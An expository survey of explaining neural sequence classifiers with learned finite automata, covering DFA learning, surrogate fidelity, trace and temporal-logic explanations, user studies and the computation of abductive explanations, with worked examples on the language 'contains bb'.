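# Counterfactual and abductive explanations of sequence models by means of learned automata

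## Sequence classifiers, finite automata and automata learning

A sequence classifier takes a finite string of symbols and returns a label, in the simplest case "accept" or "reject". Examples include a program that scans a DNA string for a known motif and a neural network that checks a log of network traffic for attacks. When the classifier is a neural network, the label comes from a long numerical computation that doesn't show why the input received it. One way to explain the label is to build a finite automaton, a small and fully specified machine, that imitates the network, and then analyse the automaton. For a particular input, the analysis can show which symbols guarantee the label (an abductive explanation) and what change to the input would alter the label (a counterfactual explanation).

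### How a neural network labels a sequence

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads its input one symbol at a time. It keeps a state vector, a list of real numbers, and at each symbol computes a new vector from the old vector and the symbol: h_(t+1) = g(h_t, x_(t+1)). When the input ends, a second function f turns the last vector into a label. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022), in *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, point out that a trained RNN of this kind is already a state machine, with a starting state, a rule for moving between states and a label for each state. Its states, however, are points in a high-dimensional space, so there are infinitely many of them.

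A Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, uses attention, which lets the computation at one position draw directly on the other positions instead of relying on a single vector passed from one symbol to the next. It reads the label off the activations at the end. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) concludes that Transformers lack a state in the RNN's sense. Adriaensen and Maene (2024) disagree in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*. They argue that a Transformer that recognises a regular language (one that a finite automaton can recognise) must simulate a state, but computes it from the whole sequence at once rather than step by step.

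"Must" may be a bit strong for Transformers, which can access earlier symbols directly. An RNN does have to produce different vectors for two beginnings that call for different treatment later, since the vector is all it carries forward. This difference doesn't matter for methods that only feed sequences in and collect labels. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the network only as a source of labels, and the same procedure works for Transformers and for LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a common type of RNN).

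### Words, languages and automata

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a word is a finite sequence of symbols from it, including the empty word, which has no symbols. A language is any set of words, so a classifier with two labels defines a language, namely the set of words it accepts.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of an alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives, for each state q and symbol x, the next state δ(q, x). The automaton begins in the start state and applies δ to each symbol of a word in turn. It accepts the word if it finishes in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the words in it.

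As a running example, take the alphabet {a, b} and the language of all words that contain bb, that is, two b's in a row. Erickson (2016), in *Finite-State Machines*, a set of lecture notes, works out a DFA for this language (he writes 0 and 1 for a and b). His first attempt remembers the last two symbols and whether the pair has turned up yet, which takes fourteen states. Most of them turn out to be redundant, and merging them leaves three:

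| State | What it records | On a | On b |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (start) | no bb so far, and the last symbol was not b | q0 | q1 |
| q1 | no bb so far, and the last symbol was b | q0 | q2 |
| q2 (accepting) | bb has occurred | q2 | q2 |

On the word abba, the automaton stays in q0 for the first a, moves to q1 and then q2, and stays in q2 for the final a. It accepts the word because q2 is an accepting state. On abab, it stays in q0 for the first a, moves to q1, returns to q0, and ends in q1. It rejects this word because q1 is not an accepting state.

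Three states is also the minimum, because the beginnings a, ab and bb each need their own state. Two beginnings of a word can share a state only if every continuation leads to the same label for both. Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025), in *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, call a continuation that separates two beginnings a distinguishing string. The string b distinguishes a from ab, because adding it gives ab, which does not contain bb, and abb, which does. The empty string distinguishes bb from the other two, because neither a nor ab contains bb.

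Two operations on languages matter for explanations. The complement of a language is the set of all words not in it. Swapping the accepting and non-accepting states of a DFA gives a DFA for the complement of its language. In the example, q0 and q1 become accepting and q2 becomes non-accepting, so the new automaton accepts exactly the words without bb. The swap works only if every state has a transition for every symbol. Some definitions allow missing transitions, and the automaton then rejects any word that would need one. In that case, one must add a non-accepting state as the target of the missing transitions before swapping.

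A language K is included in a language L when every word of K is also in L. Any claim that all words of a certain form get the same label is a claim of inclusion. For DFAs, a program can decide such a claim even if it covers infinitely many words, because K is included in L exactly when K and the complement of L have no word in common. The program checks this by running the automata for K and for the complement of L on the same input, treating each pair of states as one combined state, and searching for a reachable pair in which both states accept. Inclusion holds if there is no such pair.

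Let K be the set of words that contain bbb and L the set of words that contain bb. A DFA for K needs four states and one for L needs three, so there are twelve pairs of states, of which six are reachable. In none of these six does the automaton for K accept while the automaton for L rejects, so K ⊆ L. The reverse inclusion fails because the word bb leads to a pair in which the automaton for L accepts and the automaton for K rejects. A failed inclusion check always yields such a word.

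No comparable search exists for neural networks in general, because of those infinitely many states. Some tools verify properties of a network directly, but Hong and colleagues note that they need access to its parameters and internal operations, and typically fix the input length beforehand. Such tools do not check properties of words of every length. This is the main reason for using an automaton.

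A DFA's alphabet has to be finite, which suits letters better than measurements. For sequences of numbers, Hong and colleagues use register automata, which also store some of the input numbers and compare later ones with them.

### Building an automaton from examples or from questions

Automata learning constructs an automaton from the observed behaviour of a system. In passive learning, the algorithm receives a fixed set of labelled words, called a sample. In active learning, it can choose words itself and ask for their labels. Fernando and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that checks whether a text is valid JSON (a common data format), which the analyst can run but whose source code they cannot see. A passive learner might get labelled examples from the program's documentation, while an active learner can run the program on any string it chooses.

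*Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata via Q-Learning* (Hosseinkhani and Leucker, 2025) defines the passive problem as finding a smallest DFA that conforms with the sample, meaning it accepts the words marked as accepted and rejects those marked as rejected. This problem is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every instance efficiently, and some popular algorithms return a conforming automaton that may be larger than necessary.

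A small sample can also mislead. Suppose the sample contains only the two words from above, abba accepted and abab rejected. A two-state automaton that accepts every word ending in a fits both, and no smaller one does, since a one-state automaton accepts everything or nothing. The two-state automaton is therefore a correct solution to the passive problem, but it accepts the wrong language. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) describes the usual remedy in theory, a sample rich enough for the learner to return an automaton for the right language, and to keep doing so however many further correctly labelled words it receives. In practice, a sample comes with no guarantee that it is rich enough.

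An active learner can look for the missing evidence. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied several types of query, and two of them became standard. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford, *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, define them as follows:

- In a membership query the learner picks a word, and the teacher (whoever or whatever answers) returns whether the word is in the target language.
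- In an equivalence query the learner proposes a whole automaton, and the teacher returns either "yes" or a counterexample, a word on which the automaton and the target language differ.

One membership query on bb is enough to refute the hypothesis "ends in a". An equivalence query would also refute it, and could return bb or the single letter a as a counterexample.

Membership queries alone are not enough to identify a regular language, a result that *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) credits to Moore. After any finite number of queries, two automata can agree on every word up to the length of the longest one queried and still differ on longer words. If the learner can also make equivalence queries, Angluin's L* algorithm finds the smallest DFA for any regular language.

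When the teacher is a trained network, membership queries are trivial to answer by running the network on the word and reading off the label. Anyone with access to the network can ask as many of these queries as their computing resources permit, which partly answers Hosseinkhani and Leucker's objection that active learning needs more access to the system than real situations often allow. Equivalence queries are harder because the network offers no finite description to compare with the proposed automaton. Practical methods approximate the answer, often by testing many words, so a "yes" means only that the test found no difference.

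### Surrogates and fidelity

A surrogate is an automaton learned to imitate a network and then analysed in the network's place. If N is the network, A the automaton and D a probability distribution over words, the fidelity of A is the probability that the two give the same label, N(w) = A(w), to a word w drawn from D.

Fidelity is defined relative to a distribution over words, and changing the distribution can change the fidelity greatly, even for the same network and surrogate. Suppose a network has learned "contains bb" perfectly, and its surrogate is a one-state automaton that accepts every word. On random words of length 4, with a and b equally likely at each position, the fidelity is 50%, since 8 of the 16 words contain bb. On random words of length 20 it is 98.3%, because only 17,711 of the 1,048,576 words do not contain bb. The surrogate still mislabels every word the network rejects,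 such as abab.

A surrogate's exact fidelity to a real network cannot be computed in practice, so it is estimated from a sample. In their experiments, Hong and colleagues draw 600 fresh sequences and accept the surrogate if it disagrees with the network on at most 30. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, a surrogate whose true fidelity is below 90% passes this test with a probability of at most 5%. This guarantee applies to the distribution from which the sequences were drawn, and it does not show where the disagreements lie.

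A surrogate can have high fidelity even when both it and the network are wrong about the task. Adriaensen and Maene separate two reasons why a learned automaton may differ from the intended language: the network may have learned a different language, or the automaton may describe the network badly. If a network trained on "contains bb" has learned "contains bb or begins with ba", a high-fidelity surrogate reproduces the mistake, and correcting it in the surrogate would lower the fidelity.

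Perfect fidelity on all words may be impossible. Weiss and colleagues mention evidence that some RNN architectures can count, and no DFA can count without a bound. A DFA can at best agree with such a network on the words that matter to the person asking, which is another reason to state the distribution.

### Two questions about one word

Take abab once more, which the three-state automaton rejects. Two questions arise:

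1. Why did the automaton reject abab?
2. What change to abab would make the automaton accept it?

*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) defines both questions precisely for finite automata. An answer to "why" is a set of symbols in the word that guarantees the label, but no longer does so if any one of them is left out. An answer to "what change" is a set of symbols whose replacement can change the label, when replacing only some of them would not be enough. A word can have several answers of either kind, and they may differ in size. The paper states the definitions only for accepted words, but they also cover rejected words, because an automaton rejects a word such as abab exactly when its complement accepts it.

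Both questions concern a single decision, whereas a good deal of work on explaining neural networks describes the whole model by extracting an automaton and presenting it as the explanation. In the running example, "It accepts exactly the words that contain bb" is a complete description of the automaton, but it does not identify which letters of abab were responsible for its rejection. Finding those letters takes a further step, which is easy with three states and a two-letter pattern. Conversely, someone can know exactly why the automaton rejected abab without knowing what it would do with ababb.

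## Why a diagram of the automaton does not explain a decision

Researchers who present an extracted automaton as the explanation of a network assume that anyone can learn why the network rejected a word by tracing the word through the diagram. Tracing answers some questions better than others.

### The automaton as its own explanation

In 2016, Hammerschmidt, Verwer and colleagues, in *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data*, asked what makes automata interpretable and named four properties:

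- People can draw an automaton, with circles for states and labelled arrows for transitions.
- Its computation is transparent. Every symbol triggers the same kind of step, and a person can check each step by hand.
- It is generative. Following the arrows produces sample words, and a program called a model checker can test whether a property holds for everything the automaton does.
- Its theory is old and familiar, so engineers who have designed systems as state machines can apply what they know to a learned one.

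Their examples show what people can learn from such a diagram. One group learned a state machine from the control software of a printer. Looking at the diagram was enough to spot deadlocks, in which the system gets stuck, and it helped uncover bugs that the developers had not known about. Hammerschmidt and colleagues themselves learned an automaton from recordings of drivers following another car. One loop runs through "slower than the car in front", "same speed", "faster" and "same speed" again, all at short distance. They interpret this as a driver hovering around the speed of the car ahead.

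Software can also convert a DFA into a regular expression, a temporal-logic formula or English, as Shvo, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interpretable Sequence Classification via Discrete Optimization*, where they train DFAs directly as classifiers. A regular expression is a compact notation for patterns, such as (a|b)\*bb(a|b)\* for "contains bb". They concede that only some computer scientists can read it. Their English version isn't easy to read either. For one small automaton that detects whether someone is heading for the coffee machine, it takes two sentences, one containing the instruction to "repeat the following zero or more times".

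The examples of the printer and the drivers both raise questions about a system's general behaviour, and the case for using a diagram to answer such questions is strong. Even so, the people looking at the diagram supplied part of the explanation. An automaton learner returns numbered states and a list of transitions. In the previous section's table for "contains bb", much of the explanation was in the column stating what each state records, which no learner would have supplied.

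### What a trace leaves out

Cuartas Granada and colleagues object to explaining a single decision by its trace, the sequence of states that the automaton visits while reading the word. They argue that a trace is a causal chain and doesn't isolate the symbols that matter.

One example is an automaton that accepts the word bbbbb along the path 0 → 2 → 5 → 5 → 5 → 5, where state 5 is accepting. The first two b's guarantee acceptance. The third b also guarantees it by itself, because this automaton accepts every five-letter word with a b in the middle. Someone following the path would conclude that the first two b's are the reason and overlook the third b, because the automaton is already in state 5 when it reads that b and stays there.

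Cuartas Granada and colleagues call the first conclusion incorrect. This seems too harsh, since they also list the first two b's as a valid explanation. The mistake is treating those b's as the only explanation and so missing a shorter one.

A trace covers only one word, so it cannot by itself establish a guarantee that covers many. Suppose the alphabet is {a, b} and the input is bbbbb. To establish that the third b suffices for the decision, one has to know what the automaton does with the other fifteen five-letter words that have b in third place. Each of these contains an a, and so uses a transition that bbbbb does not.

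A trace can mislead even in the three-state automaton for "contains bb". The automaton rejects abab, passing through the states q0, q0, q1, q0, q1. The first a matters even though it leaves the automaton in q0, because replacing it with b gives bbab, which the automaton accepts. Each b changes the state, but replacing either or both with a gives aaab, abaa or aaaa, which the automaton also rejects. The two a's alone guarantee the rejection. A reader who judged symbols by whether they change the state would keep both b's and discard the first a.

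Traces are also biased towards early symbols. On bbb, the same automaton enters its accepting state after the second b, so the first two b's look like the reason it accepts, although the last two would explain this equally well.

A careful reader can find a correct explanation by consulting the whole diagram, including the arrows that the word didn't use. For every symbol that is free to vary, the reader follows all the arrows that leave the current state and keeps a list of the states the automaton might now be in. If no state on the final list has the wrong label, the remaining symbols guarantee the decision. But the reader is then computing the explanation by hand, and has to repeat the work for every candidate set of symbols. This takes a few minutes with four letters and three states, but hardly anyone would do it with a hundred letters and dozens of states.

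### Automata too large to read

A diagram can also be too large to serve as an explanation. Cuartas Granada and colleagues prove that some languages require enormous DFAs even though every decision has a tiny explanation. Their proof uses, for each number n, the language of all words over {a, b} whose n-th symbol from the end is a.

A DFA reads a word from left to right, and any symbol could be the last, so its state must record the last n symbols. For n = 3, the beginnings aab and abb differ in their second letter. Adding an a gives aaba and abba. The third symbol from the end is a in aaba and b in abba, so the labels differ, and the two beginnings can't lead to the same state. The same argument works for any two different beginnings of length n, because adding the right number of letters moves a place where they differ into the n-th position from the end. There are 2^n such beginnings,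 so every DFA for the language needs at least 2^n states, which is 1,024 for n = 10 and more than a million for n = 20.

The explanation of a decision, meanwhile, consists of one position. Let n be 10 and take a word of twenty letters. If the eleventh letter is a, the automaton accepts the word whatever the other nineteen letters are, and if it is b, the automaton rejects it. Changing that letter is also the only way to change the label without changing the length. (A word with fewer than n letters has no n-th symbol from the end. The automaton rejects every word of that length, so no letter needs to stay fixed.)

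This argument is decisive against the diagram, since nobody can take in 1,024 circles and 2,048 arrows, but it is much weaker against other descriptions of the whole model. The regular expression for n = 10, (a|b)\*a(a|b)^9, fits on one line, and "the tenth symbol from the end is a" is shorter than many explanations of single decisions. Someone who favours global descriptions can accept the argument and ask for a better format than a diagram. They would still have to find the short description, which isn't obvious from a table of 1,024 numbered states.

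The proof also concerns languages chosen to be bad for DFAs, but large automata do occur in practice. To test their method, Cuartas Granada and colleagues combined 98 patterns that security software uses to recognise malicious file-transfer traffic. The resulting automaton had 30,590 states and about 2.75 million transitions. It was nondeterministic, meaning a state can have several possible next states for the same symbol, and their software could not convert it into a DFA.

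### Temporal logic in place of a diagram

Ghosh and Neider (2020), in *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs*, followed up the idea of a better format. Their complaint about DFAs is that they describe how to compute a language and not what the language is. Their program, LEXR, explains an RNN with a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences. LTL adds four main operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

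- X p: p holds at the next position.
- F p: p holds at this position or some later one.
- G p: p holds at this position and all later ones.
- p U q: q holds at this position or a later one, and p holds at every position before that.

"Contains bb" becomes F(b ∧ X b), which means that at some point there is a b and the next symbol is also a b.

LEXR explains a network's behavior only on the words that the user selects with a query, written as an LTL formula. It looks for another LTL formula that describes which of those words the network accepts. Suppose a network accepts a, aa, aaa and so on, and b, bb, bbb and so on, but no mixtures. For the query F a ("words with at least one a"), the right answer is G a ("all symbols are a").

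LEXR alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy logical constraints, to find the smallest formula that fits all the labelled words gathered so far. The verifier then draws random words and compares the formula with the network. If the two disagree on a word, the learner receives that word and tries again. Otherwise, LEXR returns the formula. In round i the verifier draws (1/ε)(i ln 2 − ln δ) words, rounded up. With ε and δ both at 0.05, as in the experiments, this is 74 words in the first round and 88 in the second. The number grows because every new formula is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. With these sample sizes, there is at most a 5% chance that LEXR returns a formula that disagrees with the network on 5% or more of words drawn from the verifier's distribution.

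LTL can't express every regular language, so the loop might never end. If LEXR reaches its time limit, 400 seconds in the experiments, it returns its latest formula without the guarantee.

Ghosh and Neider tested LEXR on six RNNs and compared it with Mayr and Yovine's DFA extraction method, after modifying that method to handle queries. They ran each experiment 250 times. The table gives average results for two of the networks, one trained to accept words containing a and the other words containing ab, over the alphabet {a, b, c}. Accuracy is agreement with the network on separate test words, taking the query into account. The last column, which is not from Ghosh and Neider, gives the size of the smallest DFA for the correct answer if the network has learned its language perfectly.

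| Network trained on | Query | Formula: size, accuracy | Extracted DFA: states, accuracy | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains a | all words | 2.0, 100% | 2.0, 100% | 2 |
| contains a | contains b | 5.0, 100% | 27.3, 98.5% | 4 |
| contains a | no words | 1.0, 100% | 80.9, 44.7% | 1 |
| contains ab | all words | 5.0, 100% | 3.0, 100% | 3 |
| contains ab | contains c | 6.9, 56.9% | 43.7, 99.0% | 6 |

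A third network had learned to check for balanced parentheses. LEXR produced fully accurate formulas for nine of twelve queries. It ran out of time on the other three, where its formulas averaged 54% accuracy. The largest formula had size 8, while the DFAs averaged at least 44 states on every query.

These numbers favour LEXR, but they are weaker evidence about automata than they seem. The extracted DFAs are several times larger than necessary on some queries, so much of their size comes from the extraction method rather than the DFA format. The strangest results come from a query that no word satisfies, for which a one-state automaton that rejects everything is exactly right, whatever the network has learned. The DFA method found this automaton for the "contains ab" network, but for the "contains a" network it returned one with about 81 states that was wrong on more than half of the test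 words. In the parentheses experiment, the same empty query produced at least 44 states. Ghosh and Neider take this kind of result as a hint that some languages are easier to learn as formulas than as DFAs. But the empty language is about the easiest there is for a DFA learner, so a fault in how they built queries into the DFA method seems more likely.

The claim that the formulas are easier to understand rests on size alone. Ghosh and Neider count a formula's distinct sub-formulas and a DFA's states, and treat the smaller number as easier to interpret, a convention they take from earlier work. They didn't ask anyone to read either. It isn't clear that one sub-formula and one state cost a reader the same effort, and one of their own results shows how little the count reveals. They trained a network on the rule that b immediately follows every a, or G(a → X b), and LEXR returned this:

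G((X(c U b)) U (b ∨ c))

LEXR's formula has a size of only 7, but most people would need some time to work out that it means every a is followed by a b, with nothing but c's in between. The formula G(a → X(c U b)) has the same meaning and size, and is much easier to read. LEXR's formula did expose a real mistake in the network, which had scored 100% on its test set but wrongly accepted words in which a c separated an a from its b.

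LEXR's formula describes a whole set of words, and as with any such description, the reader still has to work out which letters of a particular word mattered.

### How well people read formal models

Few researchers have tested whether people understand diagrams and formulas. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) looked at 25 papers that presented temporal-logic specifications as interpretable. None had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

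They then ran an experiment with 62 participants, some of whom knew formal methods. Each participant saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with a specification that restricted what the blue team could do. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game. If not, they had to say whether no plan could meet it or some plan that met it could lose. They got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give about 33%.

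Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as raw formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. They found no significant effect of format or complexity, although the specifications ranged from 17 to 49 symbols. Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly (a rank correlation of 0.28 with the score). Participants tended to call specifications valid when they weren't, and were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

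This suggests that making a specification smaller or drawing it better does not ensure that people will understand it. The task resembles finding a guarantee in a diagram, since both require the reader to consider every run that a description allows. Still, the participants weren't reading automata or explaining a classifier, and capture the flag adds other difficulties. People do better on simpler tasks. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) tested students and researchers who already knew LTL. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, they were generally good at translating formulas into English but made many mistakes translating English into formulas. This is somewhat encouraging for LEXR, at least with trained readers.

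*DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a test of automata. The tool groups similar state vectors of an RNN into fewer states and displays them as a state diagram. A study with 28 programmers compared it with LIME, a popular method that scores the importance of each part of an input by fitting a simple model around that input. The DeepSeer users described the network's behaviour more thoroughly and were better at finding the causes of wrong predictions.

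So a state diagram can be part of a tool that helps people explain individual decisions. But DeepSeer also attached typical words and phrases to each state, showed the path of a chosen sentence along with the network's prediction after each word, and let users look up similar sentences. The study can't separate the diagram's contribution from that of these other features. There seems to be no published experiment in which people received a plain diagram of a DFA and had to determine which symbols were responsible for a decision. Formal explanations also lack such evidence. Cuartas Granada and colleagues state that their experiments measure how fast their algorithms run, not how meaningful the results are to people.

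### When a diagram is enough

For some languages, though, a diagram explains a single decision better than a list of symbols does. Consider the language of all words over {a, b} with an even number of b's. Its DFA has two states, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far". Changing any one letter of a word changes its label, so the label is guaranteed only if every letter stays fixed. The abductive explanation for a word of a hundred letters is all hundred positions, which is correct but nearly useless, while the two-state diagram makes the decision clear at a glance. LTL doesn't help, because this is a standard example of a regular language that it can't express.

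The languages with 2^n states are the opposite case, where the diagram is too large to read but a single position explains the decision. Automata extracted from Transformers, at roughly 30 states, fall between these extremes. With an alphabet of four symbols, such an automaton has about 120 transitions. A patient reader can trace one word through the diagram but would struggle to check all the variants of that word by eye.

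Whether a diagram explains enough depends on the reader's question as much as on the automaton's size. Someone looking for deadlocks in a printer needs to know about every possible run, which no explanation of a single run can provide, while someone whose input was rejected wants to know about that input and may not care what the model does with others. Hammerschmidt and colleagues make a case for automata, but they also write that interpretation depends on what the user needs and is not inherent in the model. Developers seem to want both kinds of explanation. In a survey of 197 machine-learning developers that Wang and colleagues cite, 61% of responses mentioned the importance of explaining a model as a whole, and 65% of respondents considered explanations of individual decisions important.

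## Abductive explanations: which symbols guarantee the label

The three-state automaton for "contains bb" rejects abab. The abductive explanation (AXp) for this rejection is the set of positions {1, 3}, because the two a's together guarantee it and neither does alone.

### From abduction in logic to classifiers

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce introduced abduction as "the process of forming an explanatory hypothesis" (quoted in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, 2026). In the classic example, someone comes home to a wet lawn and infers that it rained (*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, 2025). The inference may be wrong, since a sprinkler could have been running.

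Logicians later gave abduction a formal definition. *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (2025) uses a version with a knowledge base, a set of hypotheses and a set of manifestations, which are the observations to be explained. An explanation is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with the knowledge base and, together with it, logically implies the manifestations. Suppose the knowledge base contains "if it rained, the lawn is wet" and "if the sprinkler ran, the lawn is wet". Then "it rained" and "the sprinkler ran" each explain the wet lawn. Assuming both is also an explanation, but not a minimal one.

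*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) applies this scheme to classifiers. The knowledge base is the classifier, translated into logical constraints. The hypotheses are the facts about the input, such as "feature 3 has the value 0", and the manifestation is the predicted label. An explanation is a set of the input's feature values that, given the classifier, implies the label. These values are always consistent with the classifier, because the input has all of them and receives that label.

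The name is a little misleading after this change. The hypotheses describe an input that is already known, so nobody has to guess whether they are true, and the label follows from them by deduction. This keeps only one part of Peirce's idea, the search for premises that would account for a given result.

For a classifier with a fixed number of features, the definition is short. Let κ be the classifier, let F be the set of all possible inputs, and let v be the input to explain, with label κ(v) = c. A set X of features is a weak AXp if

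for every x in F: if x_i = v_i for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

An AXp is a weak AXp that stops being one if any feature is left out. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) explains that without this minimality condition, the set of all features would always qualify.

An abductive explanation guarantees only the label, and *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that it doesn't show how confident the model is across the inputs that fit the explanation. A network might give one of these inputs the label with 99% confidence and another with 51%. A DFA either accepts or rejects, so this matters only when someone applies the explanation to a network.

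### What changes when the input is a sequence

The simplest way to apply this definition to a word of length n is to treat its n positions as features, each of which can take any symbol of the alphabet as its value. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) does this for formulas instead of automata. Its inputs are traces, sequences of moments with several events that may or may not occur at each moment. An explanation "locks" some of these events and non-events and lets the rest vary, but the number of moments stays the same.

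In one of the paper's examples, a delivery robot must charge in the moment right after any low-battery signal. A two-moment trace with a low-battery signal in the second moment breaks this rule. That signal on its own is an AXp, because the trace has no third moment in which the robot could charge. If the trace could be longer, the signal alone would not guarantee a violation.

The length of the input is therefore an implicit part of the explanation. For example, the automaton for "contains bb" rejects the word b, and the AXp is the empty set because every one-letter word is too short to contain bb. The word's length explains the rejection, but a set of positions can't express it.

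Cuartas Granada and colleagues give a more general definition that allows the length to vary. An explanation is a language from a collection of candidates chosen in advance. Let w be a word that the automaton A accepts, and let L(A) be the set of all words it accepts. A weak AXp is a candidate language X such that w ∈ X and X ⊆ L(A). An AXp is a weak AXp that doesn't lie inside a larger one. For a rejected word, the same definition applies with the complement of A.

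A "minimal" explanation is now a language that is as large as possible, because fixing the symbols at fewer positions lets more words fit the explanation.

Cuartas Granada and colleagues allow only patterns built from w as candidate explanations. If every regular language were allowed, the largest one that fits would be L(A) itself, and the explanation would be that A accepts w because w is one of the words A accepts. A pattern keeps some symbols of w and replaces each of the others with "any string of length between l and u", where l is 0 or 1 and u is at least 1. The word w always fits its own patterns, because each symbol is a string of length 1.

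With l = u = 1, each freed position holds exactly one symbol, and the definition is the same as for fixed features. In the patterns below, ? stands for any one symbol. The pattern for abab and {1, 3} is a?a?, which covers aaaa, aaab, abaa and abab, none of which contains bb. {1, 3} is the only AXp for abab, because freeing the first letter allows bbab and freeing the third allows abbb, so every set that guarantees the label must include both positions. For the accepted word abba, the only AXp is {2, 3}, with the pattern ?bb?.

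### Three rules for replacing a symbol

Here, an explanation language is the rule for what may fill a freed position. Cuartas Granada and colleagues consider three: one symbol (l = u = 1), any non-empty string (l = 1, no upper limit) and any string, including the empty one (l = 0, no upper limit).

They illustrate the difference with an automaton over the letters a to z that accepts four kinds of words:

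- abc followed by one or more d's
- ab, then one letter from c to z, then one or more e's
- b, then one or more c's, then da
- b followed by one or more c's

The automaton rejects ceccd. For some sets of letters, the table shows whether they guarantee this rejection under each rule. Where they don't, it gives an accepted word as a counterexample. The second and fourth rows extend the original example.

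| Letters kept from ceccd | One symbol | Non-empty string | Any string |
|---|---|---|---|
| second letter, e | yes | no: abeeee | no: abeeee |
| first letter, c | yes | yes | yes |
| second and third letters, ec | yes, but e is enough | yes | yes |
| last two letters, cd | yes | yes | no: abcd |

At fixed length, the e in second place is enough to guarantee rejection, because every accepted word has b or c there. The pattern is ?e???, though Cuartas Granada and colleagues print it with only three free symbols, one too few for a five-letter word. The e is no longer enough once the free positions may hold longer strings. For example, putting ab in the first and e in each of the other three gives abeeee, which the automaton accepts. Keeping the c after the e as well restores the guarantee, because no accepted word contains ec.

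The last row separates the other two rules. The only accepted word that ends in cd is abcd, which has two letters before the cd, while the pattern has three freed positions there. So abcd fits the pattern if a position may be empty, but not if each must hold at least one letter.

A set of positions that guarantees the label under a more permissive rule also guarantees it under a stricter one. Cuartas Granada and colleagues prove this by noting that the permissive pattern covers every word the strict pattern covers, so if the larger set of words lies inside L(A), the smaller set does too. The first row of the table shows that the converse fails. A guarantee that extends to longer and shorter words usually requires some extra letters.

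Sometimes an AXp must include every symbol in the word. If a freed position can hold any non-empty string, then freeing any one letter of abab makes room for bb, which the automaton accepts, so the only AXp is the entire word. The same is true of rejections by any automaton that accepts a word if a certain pattern occurs anywhere in it, such as a motif in a DNA string, because a single freed position can hold the whole pattern. Acceptances can have shorter explanations. For example, the bb in abba is an AXp under all three rules. The permissive rules are therefore good for explaining why a program that searches for a pattern found it, but poor for explaining why it didn't.

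With permissive rules, listing positions also differs slightly from the definition of an AXp. Under the any-string rule, keeping letters 2 and 3 of ceccd gives the words that contain ec. Keeping letters 2 and 4 gives the words with an e and, somewhere after it, a c. Both sets guarantee rejection, and removing a letter from either loses that guarantee, so both are minimal by position. But the definition compares languages, and the second language contains the first, so only the second can be an AXp. The algorithms of Cuartas Granada and colleagues compare positions.

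The right rule depends on how the real inputs vary. In a record with fixed fields, one value can only replace another, so the one-symbol rule is natural. In an event log, where entries may be missing or repeated, a guarantee that assumes the same length is less useful.

### Computing one explanation

To find an AXp, Cuartas Granada and colleagues start with the whole word and free one position at a time:

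1. Let X be the set of all positions, so that only w itself fits the pattern.
2. Take the next position i and form the pattern that keeps every position in X except i.
3. Check whether all words that fit this pattern get the same label as w.
4. If they do, remove i from X for good. If not, leave it in.
5. Return X once every position has had its turn.

Ignatiev and colleagues use the same loop for neural networks. The difference is in step 3. They pass the question to a general-purpose constraint solver, whereas for a DFA it is an inclusion check of the kind described in the first section. On abab, with one symbol per freed position, the algorithm goes through four patterns:

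| Position tried | Pattern | Accepted word that fits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ?bab | bbab | keep |
| 2 | a?ab | none | free |
| 3 | a??b | abbb | keep |
| 4 | a?a? | none | free |

One pass is enough because any position the algorithm keeps early on is still necessary at the end. When the algorithm tried to free position 1, all the other letters were fixed, and bbab was a counterexample. Fewer letters are fixed by the end, so bbab would still fit the pattern if position 1 were freed. In general, freeing more positions never removes a counterexample. So no position can be removed from the final set, either alone or as part of a group, since freeing a group allows every word that freeing one of its positions allows.

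The running time is O(|Σ| m n²) for an alphabet Σ, a DFA with m states and a word of length n. The pattern is an automaton with a chain of n + 1 states, one for each number of symbols read so far. Freeing a position changes only the transitions between two consecutive states. The inclusion check runs the chain and the complement of the DFA in parallel, so it visits at most m(n + 1) pairs of states and tries |Σ| symbols from each. Each check therefore takes O(|Σ| m n) steps, and there are n checks. The other two rules add at most one state to the chain for each freed position, so the bound stays the same.

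For a DFA with 30 states, an alphabet of four symbols and a word of 100 letters, this takes about 1.2 million steps, which is trivial for a computer. Listing the words one by one would be infeasible, since a pattern with only 20 freed positions covers about a trillion of them.

Other descriptions of a classifier do not allow such a fast check. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) cites a proof that testing whether a set of features is a weak AXp is coNP-complete for classifiers in general, so no known method is efficient on every instance. Fionda and colleagues prove the same for temporal-logic formulas, even when the trace length is fixed.

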